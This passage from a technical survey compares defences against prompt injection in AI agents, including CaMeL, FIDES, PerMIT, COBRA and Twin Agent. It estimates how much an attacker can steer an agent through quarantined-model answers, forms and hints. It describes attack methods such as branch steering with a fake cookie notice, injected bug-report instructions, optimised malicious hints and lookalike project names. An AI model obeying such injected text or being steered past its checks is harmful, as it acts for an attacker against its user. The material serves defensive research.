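Costa and colleagues' example policies don't make up for this, because they check only the labels on the action the agent is about to take. But Costa and colleagues point out that the software could keep the whole labelled history and check any condition on it. They mention this for enforcing rules about sequences of actions, but it would also work for a rule that counts answers.

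FIDES does not restrict follow-up questions, and one of its examples contains one. A user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The agent asks the quarantined model whether any does, inspects the yes/no answer, and then asks for the meeting details. Those details stay in a variable that the agent passes directly to the calendar tool. The label correctly records that one bit determined whether an event was created, but an attacker who wrote the email also chose the date and participants.

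Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded. But the version they tested left out constrained decoding, which most of the tasks didn't need. The results therefore don't show what an attacker could achieve through yes/no answers.

The formal guarantee also still allows steering. Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, under which secrets can't flow directly into public outputs along any given sequence of steps. It doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which steps the agent took. They considered a stronger property that would, but judged it too restrictive for a useful agent. The equivalent of explicit secrecy for trust would stop an attacker's data from flowing directly into trusted values, but would still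 let that data decide which step comes next, which is how follow-up answers steer an agent.

### Endorsing from a small list

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that a reviewer looking at a run of FIDES can't tell an intended exception from a leak. In their LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, endorsement is a visible instruction in the program. (The calculus came up earlier for its account of endorsement cascades, in which one endorsed answer decides whether another endorsement takes place.)

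In one of their examples, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of *n* categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The attacker can therefore contribute at most log₂ *n* bits, or two bits for four categories.

The program enforces this by endorsing a copy of the answer and comparing the copy with the list. If the copy matches an entry, the program uses the copy. Otherwise it returns the original, which is still untrusted. If the program compared the answer before endorsing it, it would be branching on an untrusted value, so everything inside the branch would become untrusted too and the endorsement would have no effect.

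The limit of log₂ *n* bits requires a list that is fixed in the program. Garby and colleagues warn that the limit would no longer hold if the list were supplied while the program runs. A fixed questionnaire and a committed question tree can both meet this condition. Open follow-ups usually can't, because the agent writes the options during the run, as FIDES allows.

The bound also covers only a single endorsement. By the counting argument, *k* endorsements from lists of *n* entries give an attacker up to *k* log₂ *n* bits, but the calculus doesn't track that total. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the bound to future work, even for one endorsement. For values that don't come from a short list, such as account numbers, they leave it to the policy writer to set an explicit bit budget.

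The safeguard against cascades treats fixed questionnaires and follow-ups very differently. It adds a mark, E, to the label of every endorsed value and blocks the endorsement of any value that already has the mark. Labels also spread through decisions, so if a program branches on a value marked E, everything it computes inside that branch gets the mark.

Suppose a program endorses the answer to "Is this a bug report?" and asks which part of the code is at fault only if the answer is yes. The second answer arrives inside the branch, so it already has the mark. The safeguard blocks the program from endorsing it, and the run stops. If the program asks both questions before branching, neither answer has the mark and the program can endorse both. The safeguard also blocks endorsement when a language model reads an endorsed answer and writes the next question, because the model's output takes on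 the label of its conversation.

With the safeguard on, a program can therefore use a fixed questionnaire but not a committed tree or open follow-ups. This restricts follow-ups more than counting transcripts would justify. The safeguard does not, however, limit the length of the questionnaire, and a thousand endorsed answers all get the same mark, E.

Garby and colleagues proved their main theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. No matter how a program uses endorsement, its secrets can't affect its public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. This guarantee holds for any program in the calculus, including agents that write and run code, so it covers all three ways of asking. But it doesn't limit how endorsed answers affect the agent's actions. They also credit FIDES with a theorem that rules out untrusted influence on its agent loop. No such theorem can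 hold for a run in which the policy lets an untrusted yes/no answer decide an action, because changing the answer changes the action.

An endorsed value can still let an attack succeed. Their test agent, Randori, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

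### Checking an answer before trusting it

In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue that limiting the size of an answer is not enough, because a single bit can send an agent down the path an attacker wants. Their system, SA-CUA, operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It endorses a value from untrusted text only if the value matches something the agent can establish from trusted sources.

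Garby and colleagues use the term *robust endorsement* for their rule against cascades. Seip and colleagues use it to mean that a value must not influence what the system compares it with or how the comparison works. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends termcolor. Asking another model whether termcolor is the right package wouldn't be robust, because an attacker could choose a name that contains an argument for choosing it. Instead, a component that has not seen the name works out what to expect, and ordinary software compares the name with that expectation.

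If a check accepts only one value, the attacker can't substitute another but can still make the check pass or fail, which gives the attacker one bit per check. Over ten checks, the attacker can produce 1,024 patterns of passes and failures if the agent continues after a failure, but only 11 if it stops at the first failure. If a check accepts several values, the attacker can also choose among them.

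Follow-up questions can build on that choice. Once SA-CUA has endorsed a value, the agent reads it as trusted and may use it to work out what to expect next, so a value that cannot affect its own check can still affect later ones. For example, an attacker might pick the less well-maintained of two acceptable packages, and the agent would then look up acceptable versions of that package.

SA-CUA has one rule that accounts for combined values. It normally reveals short items on the screen, such as prices and dates, because they are too short to contain an instruction. It keeps them hidden if other items in the same row or column would also become visible, since together they might form free text. This rule applies to neighbouring items on one screen and doesn't add up answers over time.

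Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a correct value with a harmful one of the same type, such as a lookalike of a colleague's address. Against an unprotected agent using Qwen3.8-27B, 43.6% of these attacks succeeded at least once in three runs. None succeeded against SA-CUA, which completed 50.9% of the tasks, compared with 53.4% for the unprotected agent. Restricting the answer's type would not have blocked the false addresses.

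The method needs a trusted source to compare with, and a coding agent often has none. The agent's tests may confirm which function fails, but not which new feature a stranger wants. SA-CUA sends a task back to the user if untrusted text defines the whole task, as in "follow the instructions on screen". A request to fix whatever the open issues describe is close to such a task.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory. It hides outside text from the privileged agent until the user, or a model acting as verifier, has seen the exact value and approved it for a particular tool. The agent may then use that value with that tool again without asking.

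Each approval covers one value, not "the other arguments of a call", so an agent can combine values that were approved separately. Suppose a tool takes a package name and a version number, and a user has approved ten names and ten versions, one at a time. The agent can make 100 different calls from those 20 approvals, and nobody has checked whether any of the combinations is safe. An attacker who controls later answers may be able to choose the combination.

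One of PerMIT's theorems, also checked in Lean, closely resembles the first step in counting transcripts. Take two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, that start alike, receive the same input from the user and use the same random numbers, but have different untrusted text in memory. Let DT be the complete record of what the system displayed for approval and what the verifier decided, and let Beh be the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

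DT(*ρ*₁) = DT(*ρ*₂) ⟹ Beh(*ρ*₁) = Beh(*ρ*₂).

The hidden text can affect the agent only by changing that record. The theorem holds for agents that revise their plans after each approved value, so it covers open follow-ups. It doesn't limit the number of possible records, which may be enormous because an approved value can be any string. The protection therefore depends on the verifier rejecting harmful values.

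### Plans written before reading

An agent can also avoid open follow-ups by writing its whole program before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system built on Willison's two-model pattern, works this way. Its privileged model turns the user's request into code. An interpreter then runs the code, labels each value by its source, and checks a policy before each tool call. The code can ask a quarantined model questions and branch on the answers, which makes it a committed question tree.

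CaMeL's labels don't always record the influence of those branches. In its normal mode, they track data but not the conditions that led the program to use the data. A strict mode also tracks the conditions, but Garby and colleagues found that it updates a variable's label only in the branch that the program takes. In their example, this gap leaks whether a bank balance is above a threshold.

The same gap could hide steering by an attacker. Suppose a program starts with the plan "update the package" and changes it to "ask a maintainer" if the quarantined model reports a security problem. If an attacker makes the model falsely answer "no", the program keeps the original plan. The plan is still labeled trusted, even though the program kept it because of the attacker's false answer.

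CaMeL also allows limited follow-up. If the code fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter prompts the privileged model to try again. The new code depends on what the model learned from the failure, but according to Garby and colleagues, its labels are reset. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce how much information reaches the model, without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues warn that someone who can rerun a program freely could extract a whole secret this way, one bit per run.

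The number of outcomes depends heavily on what the privileged model learns from a failure. Suppose an attacker can make any attempt fail and the loop allows ten attempts. If the model learns only that an attempt failed, there are 11 possible histories: success on one of the ten attempts, or no success at all. If it can distinguish four kinds of error, the number of histories is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^10 = 1,398,101,

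or about 20 bits. The questions that the code asks within each attempt would add more.

Randori removes this channel by having the agent test and repair its code in an artificial environment, where every tool response is trusted, until the code works. The agent then runs the code on real data and makes no further repairs. The final program can still branch on answers, but no real answer can prompt the agent to write new code.

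A plan written in advance usually covers only one request. If the user reads the result and makes another request, the second plan may depend on untrusted answers from the first. SPA, a system from August 2026, extends plan-first control across multiple user requests.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* provides a formal model of plan-first agents called PlanTERS. The paper compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and policy checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent would reveal the same difference. The paper's proofs, which include verdicts on 25 small example agents, take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker.

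Three of the examples include a quarantined model. In the first, the plan reads a user's private notes and a stranger's email, has the quarantined model write a reply, and sends it. An injection in the email can make the model quote the notes, so this agent can leak them. The second adds labels like CaMeL's and blocks any message computed from the notes. It is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but it also blocks the legitimate reply.

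In the third example, the plan sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the label check. An injected answer can still make the plan send 1 for some notes and 0 for others, which reveals one bit about them. A committed question tree with ten such branches could reveal ten bits. PlanTERS would give the same verdict in both cases, that the agent leaks.

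Another example in the paper shows more directly that relative security doesn't measure how much information leaks. Suppose a secret is a number from 1 to 1,024, and the reference agent lets a stranger guess it once and says whether the guess was right. For any two possible secrets, there is a guess that distinguishes them. An agent that an injection tricks into sending the whole number is therefore relatively secure, even though it reveals ten bits and the reference agent gives only one yes/no reply. A stricter version of the definition rules out this agent but doesn't count bits either.

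PlanTERS can represent fixed questionnaires and committed trees, since its plans can branch on answers and include earlier answers in later questions. It excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow, so it can't represent open follow-ups. It also excludes quantitative guarantees, as well as attacks that make an agent act wrongly without revealing anything, such as a false answer that leads to the wrong repair.

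| System | Fixed questionnaire | Committed tree | Open follow-ups | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Yes | Yes | Yes | Influence on which step comes next; the total from several answers |
| LLMbda calculus | Yes | Yes, unless the safeguard against cascades is on | Yes, unless the safeguard is on | Steering through endorsed answers |
| SA-CUA | Yes | Yes | Yes | The attacker's choice among acceptable values; secrecy |
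| PerMIT | Yes | Yes | Yes | How much approved values can convey; how they combine |
| CaMeL | Yes | Yes | Only through retries | No formal theorem; influence that bypasses its labels |
| PlanTERS | Yes | Yes | No | Amounts; wrong actions that reveal nothing |

### A label that counts

Labels could keep a count if they recorded individual answers. Each answer would get its own identifier, and a value's label would list every answer that influenced it, along with the number of options each one had. Joining two labels would merge their lists, and an answer that appeared in both would count once. Ten different yes/no answers would produce a list of ten, and a policy could multiply their numbers of options to get 1,024 possible combinations. This would fit into FIDES, which only requires that labels have an order and a join.

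A limit on that product also works for follow-up questions. Suppose the controller refuses any question that would take the product above *P*. If each answer is chosen at random, with equal chances for every option, the probability of a particular exchange is one divided by its product, so it is at least 1/*P*. The probabilities of all possible exchanges add up to 1, so there can be at most *P* exchanges.

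For this to work, the count must carry over from one attempt to the next, much as a privacy filter tracks total privacy loss over a whole exchange. If the count restarted with every retry, as CaMeL's labels do, an agent with a limit of 1,024 could go through more than a million combinations in two attempts.

An attacker may also be able to use up the limit. In one PlanTERS example, a policy allows an agent to send one message. The agent first sends an injected message containing a password-reset code, so the policy blocks the legitimate reply. With a limit on answers, an attacker could steer the agent towards a question with hundreds of options, which would use up the limit before the agent can ask a later question that might have exposed the attack. A designer could prevent this by reserving part of the limit for questions that the agent must always ask.

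## Experiments on coding agents given typed answers or short hints

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested two coding agents that repair bugs without reading the bug report. One agent gets a single completed form, and the other can get a short written hint at every step. Both experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a repair works.

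### One form for each bug report

The agent that gets a form comes from Jacob and colleagues, who call their method type-directed privilege separation. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and explores its own copy of the repository with shell commands. (Most quarantined models have no tools. This one works in isolation, and its edits don't go into the final repair.) It then fills in a form with:

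- the kind of bug, from a list of 52
- the expected size of the repair: small and local, spread over several places, or complex
- a list of code regions, each with a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior"

A planner receives the form and a clean copy of the code, but not the bug report, and writes three repair plans in ordinary language. A quarantined judge, which has the bug report, compares the plans in pairs and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then uses the form and the chosen plan to repair a fresh copy of the code.

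The judge makes this design slightly more adaptive than a fixed questionnaire. It always answers the same question, but the planner writes the three options after seeing the form, so they depend on earlier answers. The judge also reads the plans alongside the attacker's text. The attacker could use that text to tell the judge to choose whichever plan changes the most files, without knowing what the plans were. This is a small case of mauling, the danger illustrated earlier by the sealed-bid auction.

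Jacob and colleagues tested the agent on 180 tasks. It solved 81 (45.0%), compared with 123 (68.3%) for an unprotected agent that read the bug reports directly. They attribute the loss to details in the reports that matter for the repair but don't fit in a form. Choosing the form's fields also took considerable testing on a separate set of tasks.

The attack added a line to each bug report asking the agent to create an unrelated file. The unprotected agent created the file in 98.9% of runs, and the protected agent never did. The form has no field that could hold such a request, so this result confirms that the design works as intended against injection.

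The result does not cover steering, which Jacob and colleagues left out of scope. An attacker could cause the form to point to a permission check and label the bug "incorrect conditional logic or predicate". The privileged agent might then loosen the check while trying to repair it. That would create a security hole, although Jacob and colleagues describe the harm from such deception as a loss of usefulness.

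### How much the form can carry

A single code region gives an attacker many options. In a repository of 1,000 files with 5,000 lines each, there are about 12.5 million ways to choose a first and last line within a file. Across all 1,000 files and eight roles, that makes about 100 billion possible regions, or roughly 37 bits. Thirty-six yes/no follow-ups have fewer possible transcripts, about 69 billion.

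The kind of bug and the size of the repair add another seven bits, and a form with five regions carries about 190 bits in total. The judge's choice among three plans adds only 1.6 bits. Almost all of the attacker's choice therefore comes from the fixed part of the design rather than from the question that depends on earlier answers.

These figures overstate the attacker's influence, since the privileged agent will probably act much the same whether the form lists lines 200 to 210 or lines 201 to 211. A designer could remove much of this excess by using function names instead of line numbers in the form. With 50 functions per file, there would be 400,000 possible regions, or about 19 bits. Jacob and colleagues didn't test a form like this, so it is unclear how many fewer repairs the agent would complete.

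The attacker doesn't need to know the code to use these options. The quarantined model explores the repository with the attacker's text in its context, so the attacker can ask for "the function that checks passwords" and leave the model to find the file and line numbers.

### Reviews and meetings

Jacob and colleagues also built a shopping agent that uses pooling, the method discussed earlier under differential privacy. A quarantined model reads each product review separately and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, which rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The agent sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

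Taking the median blocks instructions and also limits the effect of false scores. If four honest reviews score 8, 8, 9 and 9, a malicious fifth review can only move the median between 8 and 9, but a score of 0 would pull the average down to 6.8. An attacker needs more than half of the reviews to set the median freely, which may take only a few fake reviews if the product has few real ones.

The protected shopping agent fully met 22.4% of 500 requests, about the same as the unprotected agent's 21.8%. An injection planted in one review made the unprotected agent miss the right product in 31.7% of the cases where it would otherwise have found it. The same attack never worked on the protected agent.

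Their third agent, which arranges meetings by email, shows how extra rounds can help an attacker even when every answer is typed. The quarantined model turns each email from the other person into a list of time slots. If none of them suits, the agent replies with times that would work for its user. The agent booked 91% of meetings correctly, compared with 90% for the unprotected agent. No attack on it extracted event descriptions from the user's calendar, while 63% of attacks on the unprotected agent did.

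But the other person could keep turning down the proposed times. The test calendars have 63 one-hour slots in a week, and each reply could reveal a few more of the free ones, while a single exchange would reveal far less. The 0% attack success rate doesn't include these leaks, because Jacob and colleagues counted only leaked event descriptions.

### A hint at every step

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets the quarantined model send the privileged agent a hint before each step. The quarantined model reads the issue, the code, and every command the privileged agent has run, along with the output. It can write up to 100 characters about what the agent needs to know next. The design borrows from residual coding, a compression technique that sends only the information the receiver doesn't already have.

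The exchange resembles one with open follow-up questions, even though the privileged agent asks none, because each hint can respond to what the agent did after the previous hints. An attacker who controls the quarantined model gets more feedback than with follow-up questions, since the model sees all of the agent's work.

These hints are free text, so they can contain instructions, which typed answers cannot. A hint of 100 lower-case letters can carry about 470 bits (26^100 possible values), nearly 13 times as many as one code region. Hu and colleagues rely on short injections being unlikely to work against the strongest models. They also remind the privileged agent to treat hints as untrusted background information and use a language model to detect and block suspicious hints, but they offer no formal guarantee.

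On 232 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the agent with hints solved 62.5% and an unprotected agent solved 61.2%, a difference of three tasks that could easily be due to chance. An agent that got no information from the issue solved none, so the hints account for all of the first agent's success. The agent with hints cost about twice as much to run as the unprotected agent.

The extra rounds may not explain why the agent given hints did better than the agent with a single form, which lost about a third of its repairs. Hints also allow free text, and the two experiments used different selections of tasks. Nobody has tested a form that the quarantined model can update at each step, or a single 100-character hint at the start. Either test would help separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of free text.

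The same problem affects a comparison with CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading anything untrusted. On the AgentDojo benchmark, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks and the agent with hints completed 62.9%. For this comparison, Hu and colleagues allowed hints of 200 characters and gave CaMeL three attempts at a working plan instead of the usual ten, which lowered CaMeL's completion rate by about four percentage points. The agent with hints was also less useful than the unprotected agent on AgentDojo's chat tasks, completing 66.7% of them compared with 90.5%.

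### An attack built for the hints

Ready-made injections succeeded in 97.0% of runs against the unprotected coding agent and in none against the agent with hints. Hu and colleagues then built a stronger attack, whose goal was either to write a secret code to a file or to delete a file.

They first used another language model to repeatedly refine malicious hints based on how the privileged agent reacted. None of the 20 resulting hints made the agent carry out the harmful action in its next step. Separately, they planted text in the bug report that made the quarantined model pass on a hint of the attacker's choosing, which worked every time. When they combined the two methods and let the agent work through whole tasks, it carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%).

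The detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of those runs, and the agent resisted in about four out of five of them. Hu and colleagues reran the 11 tasks in which the attack had succeeded five times each, and none of the 55 reruns ended in the harmful action. They conclude that the attack's success was largely random. An attacker who can file many issues could still benefit. If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success, 15 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success.

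The rise from 0.0% in a single step to 4.7% over full runs is weak evidence that extra rounds help the attacker. If Hu and colleagues tried each of the 20 hints once, a true single-step rate of 4.7% would still have produced no successes about 38% of the time.

If the rise is real, it may come from repetition alone. Suppose a run has 30 steps and a malicious hint has a 0.16% chance of working at each one. The chance that at least one hint works during the run is then about 4.7%, even if the agent's progress doesn't affect the hints. A fixed schedule of 30 hints would give the attacker as many attempts.

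The attack made little use of the feedback the design provides. Each run used one prepared hint, and Hu and colleagues did not optimise an attack over several turns because of the cost. An attacker could use early hints to give a false account of the bug and later ones to propose a harmful change that fits it. The 4.7% success rate therefore doesn't measure how well an attack that adapts to the agent's progress would work. It also excludes bad repairs that the agent wrote because of false hints, since only the two harmful actions counted as success.

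Hu and colleagues also varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters, then removed it. Longer hints tended to help the agent solve more tasks, but they also made the optimised attack more successful. The researchers measured usefulness on only 20 tasks, so each task changes the result by five percentage points. The attack test covered a single step, so it shows the effect of a wider channel but not of more rounds.

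### Steering an agent down its own plan

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested question trees fixed in advance on agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They adapted CaMeL so that a planner writes the whole program, with all its branches, before any model looks at the screen. A quarantined model then describes the screen, finds buttons and answers the yes/no questions that decide which branch the program takes.

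These programs are much more complicated than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, with an average of 24 branches that depend on what the quarantined model returns, compared with two. A program with 24 yes/no branches has 25 possible paths if a "no" always ends the run, and about 16.8 million if it reaches every branch regardless of earlier answers.

An attacker can't add steps to such a program but can influence which of its steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their main example, the attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Plans for web tasks usually include a step to accept cookies, so the quarantined model finds the false notice and the agent, following its plan exactly, clicks it and is taken to the attacker's website.

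With no further defence, the attack succeeded whenever the plan handled cookies in the usual way. Foerster and colleagues then tried two defences that use additional models to check the quarantined model's output. The first compared the output with the web page's underlying structure. It caught six of ten attacks and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The second added a comparison with the screenshot. It caught five of ten more advanced attacks and raised false alarms on three of the 17 harmless tasks. A separate attack, which subtly altered the pixels of an advertisement, got past both kinds of check.

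The cookie attack works because the same question appears in many plans. When Foerster and colleagues had a planner write several programs for the same task, the programs shared few complete paths, but they all used the same routines for cookies and failed clicks. A coding agent that asks the same opening question about every issue is predictable in the same way, whether it then uses a fixed questionnaire, a tree or open follow-ups. Later follow-ups may be harder to predict, which helps against an attacker who can't practise on a copy of the agent.

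Foerster and colleagues also consider how many false answers different attacks need. One is enough to send the agent to the wrong website or make its task fail. Redirecting a payment requires at least two that fit together, such as one about the recipient and one about the confirmation button, and is possible only if the task already includes a payment. The number matters when an attacker controls only some of the answers. One false answer might get a security report closed, while a particular harmful edit to the code might require several.

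### Limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a committed plan protects an agent by itself. It tested two kinds of agent against 74 attacks. A standard agent, which chooses each step after looking at the screen, failed in 94.4% of cases. An agent with a committed plan and a quarantined model failed in 89.5%. Some of these attacks changed a value, such as a destination or a form field, and didn't need to change the branch.

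The paper's own system, COBRA, attaches limits to every branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits specify which websites, operations and values the branch may use, and ordinary software checks each web request and tool call against them. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full test, including those that can't run on the other two agents. It kept 97% of the usefulness of the agent with a plain committed plan and wrongly blocked four of 138 harmless runs.

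The attacker still has some choice despite this 0%. Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point, and false answers that satisfy the limits can still select a branch. COBRA therefore reduces the harm that each possible transcript can lead to, but not the number of possible transcripts. Their attacker also can't see the committed plan, so it is weaker than the worst-case attacker assumed here.

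In a test on GitLab and Reddit, 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded when COBRA limited only which websites the agent could contact. In one of them, the user asked the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and an injection tried to add a key that gives access to a repository. COBRA blocked all 14 when it also had a list of each site's operations and limited which ones each branch could use.

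A coding agent could have similar limits. If the first answer is "documentation problem", the controller could restrict the agent to editing documentation for the rest of the exchange. An attacker who falsely gives that answer could damage a tutorial but couldn't change the program. Open follow-ups would also work if the designer fixed the first question and its limits in advance. Later questions could narrow the agent's permissions but not widen them.

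Writing all the branches in advance lowered COBRA's completion rate on a set of 361 computer tasks. With the same model in both roles and up to five attempts per task, COBRA completed 38.8% of the tasks with Sonnet 5, compared with 51.0% for a standard agent that could look at the screen before each step. With Kimi K2.5, the rates were 25.5% and 42.1%. Zingrillo and colleagues recovered some successes on the first attempt by merging five plans into one. A merged plan covers more situations, but it can also give an attacker more branches to choose from.

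### Comparing fixed questions with follow-ups

No published experiment appears to test attacks on the same coding agent both when it can ask only fixed questions and when it can also ask follow-ups. Existing results are hard to compare because the agents, tasks and attacks differ.

| Study | What the quarantined model returns | Tasks completed, unprotected and protected | Attack success, unprotected and protected |
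|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, bug fixing | One typed form, then the number of a plan | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, bug fixing | A hint of up to 100 characters at each step | 61.2%, 62.5% | 97.0%, 0.0% (4.7% with the optimised attack) |
| Zingrillo and colleagues, computer use with Sonnet 5 for tasks and other models for attacks | Answers within a committed plan, with limits on each branch | 51.0%, 38.8% | 94.4%, 0% |
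| Nikolić and colleagues, GitLab attack test | Typed answers to open follow-ups | 100%, 100% | 17%, 0% |

In the GitLab test, Nikolić and colleagues told their agent to post one comment if an issue mentioned critical data loss and another if it didn't. A false answer would have made the agent post the wrong comment, but they counted an attack as successful only if it achieved one of 12 other goals, such as deleting a project.

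Foerster and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they built a second version of their agent on FIDES, the Microsoft design described earlier. The second version's planner chooses one step at a time and may read yes/no answers before choosing the next. They ran both versions on 60 tasks that an unprotected agent had already solved. The committed version completed 25 on the first attempt and 39 within five attempts, while the step-by-step version completed 20 and 40.

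Follow-ups brought no clear gain in usefulness, and they required much more processing. On a smaller set of tasks, the step-by-step version processed about 30 times as much text as the unprotected agent, while the committed version processed about twice as much. The attack results cover only the committed version, so the two versions can't be compared on security.

Foerster and colleagues recognised that a step-by-step planner could learn everything about a hidden value by asking enough yes/no questions. They limited it to five uses of any one value and 70 calls per run, which guarantees that the run ends. Five yes/no answers have only 32 possible combinations, so the planner can learn little from a single value. Over a whole run, 70 answers have more than a billion trillion combinations, which allows a great deal of steering.

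Nikolić and colleagues limit their agent to five questions about each hidden part of a page and ten options per multiple-choice question. Five such questions have 100,000 possible combinations of answers, or about 17 bits. The agent sets the range for numerical answers itself, so those can carry more information.

To test what false answers could do, the researchers had a language model play an attacker who controlled every answer, and looked for harmful results on GitLab tasks. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent fail, for example by falsely indicating that a completed action hadn't worked. Two were security problems, because they could make the agent act on the wrong repository or give the wrong person access to a project. This suggests that the user's request can keep an attacker's options fairly limited, but the search wasn't exhaustive. If the user instead asked the agent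 to fix whatever the open issues describe, the answers would determine much more of what the agent does.

The first of these two attacks depends on the order of the questions. A user asks the agent to invite someone to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it goes down the list, asks the quarantined model whether each project is "dotfiles", and stops at the first yes. An attacker's project appears earlier in the list than the real one, and its name makes the quarantined model answer yes. The agent then invites the person to the attacker's project and never asks about the real one.

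Nikolić and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, asking about all the projects at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. The quarantined model reads each name in a fresh context, so the attacker's project can't change the answer about the real one. Both would get a yes, and the agent would detect the conflict. The attacker could still stop the task but couldn't redirect it.

With ten projects, stopping at the first yes gives 11 possible transcripts, while asking about all ten gives 1,024. Asking all ten fixed questions is still safer here, because the attacker controls only one answer and the agent always sees the honest answer that contradicts it. If the attacker controlled all ten answers, asking about every project wouldn't help, since the model could say no to the real project and yes to the false one.

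A direct test would use the same agent, issues and answer options for both methods, and replace the quarantined model with an attacker who picks the answers. The testers would count harmful repairs and wrongly closed issues as well as obeyed injections. With ten yes/no questions per issue, trying every transcript for 50 issues under both methods would take about 102,000 runs if the agent were deterministic. A language model could search for the worst transcripts with far fewer runs, as in the GitLab study, but it might miss some.
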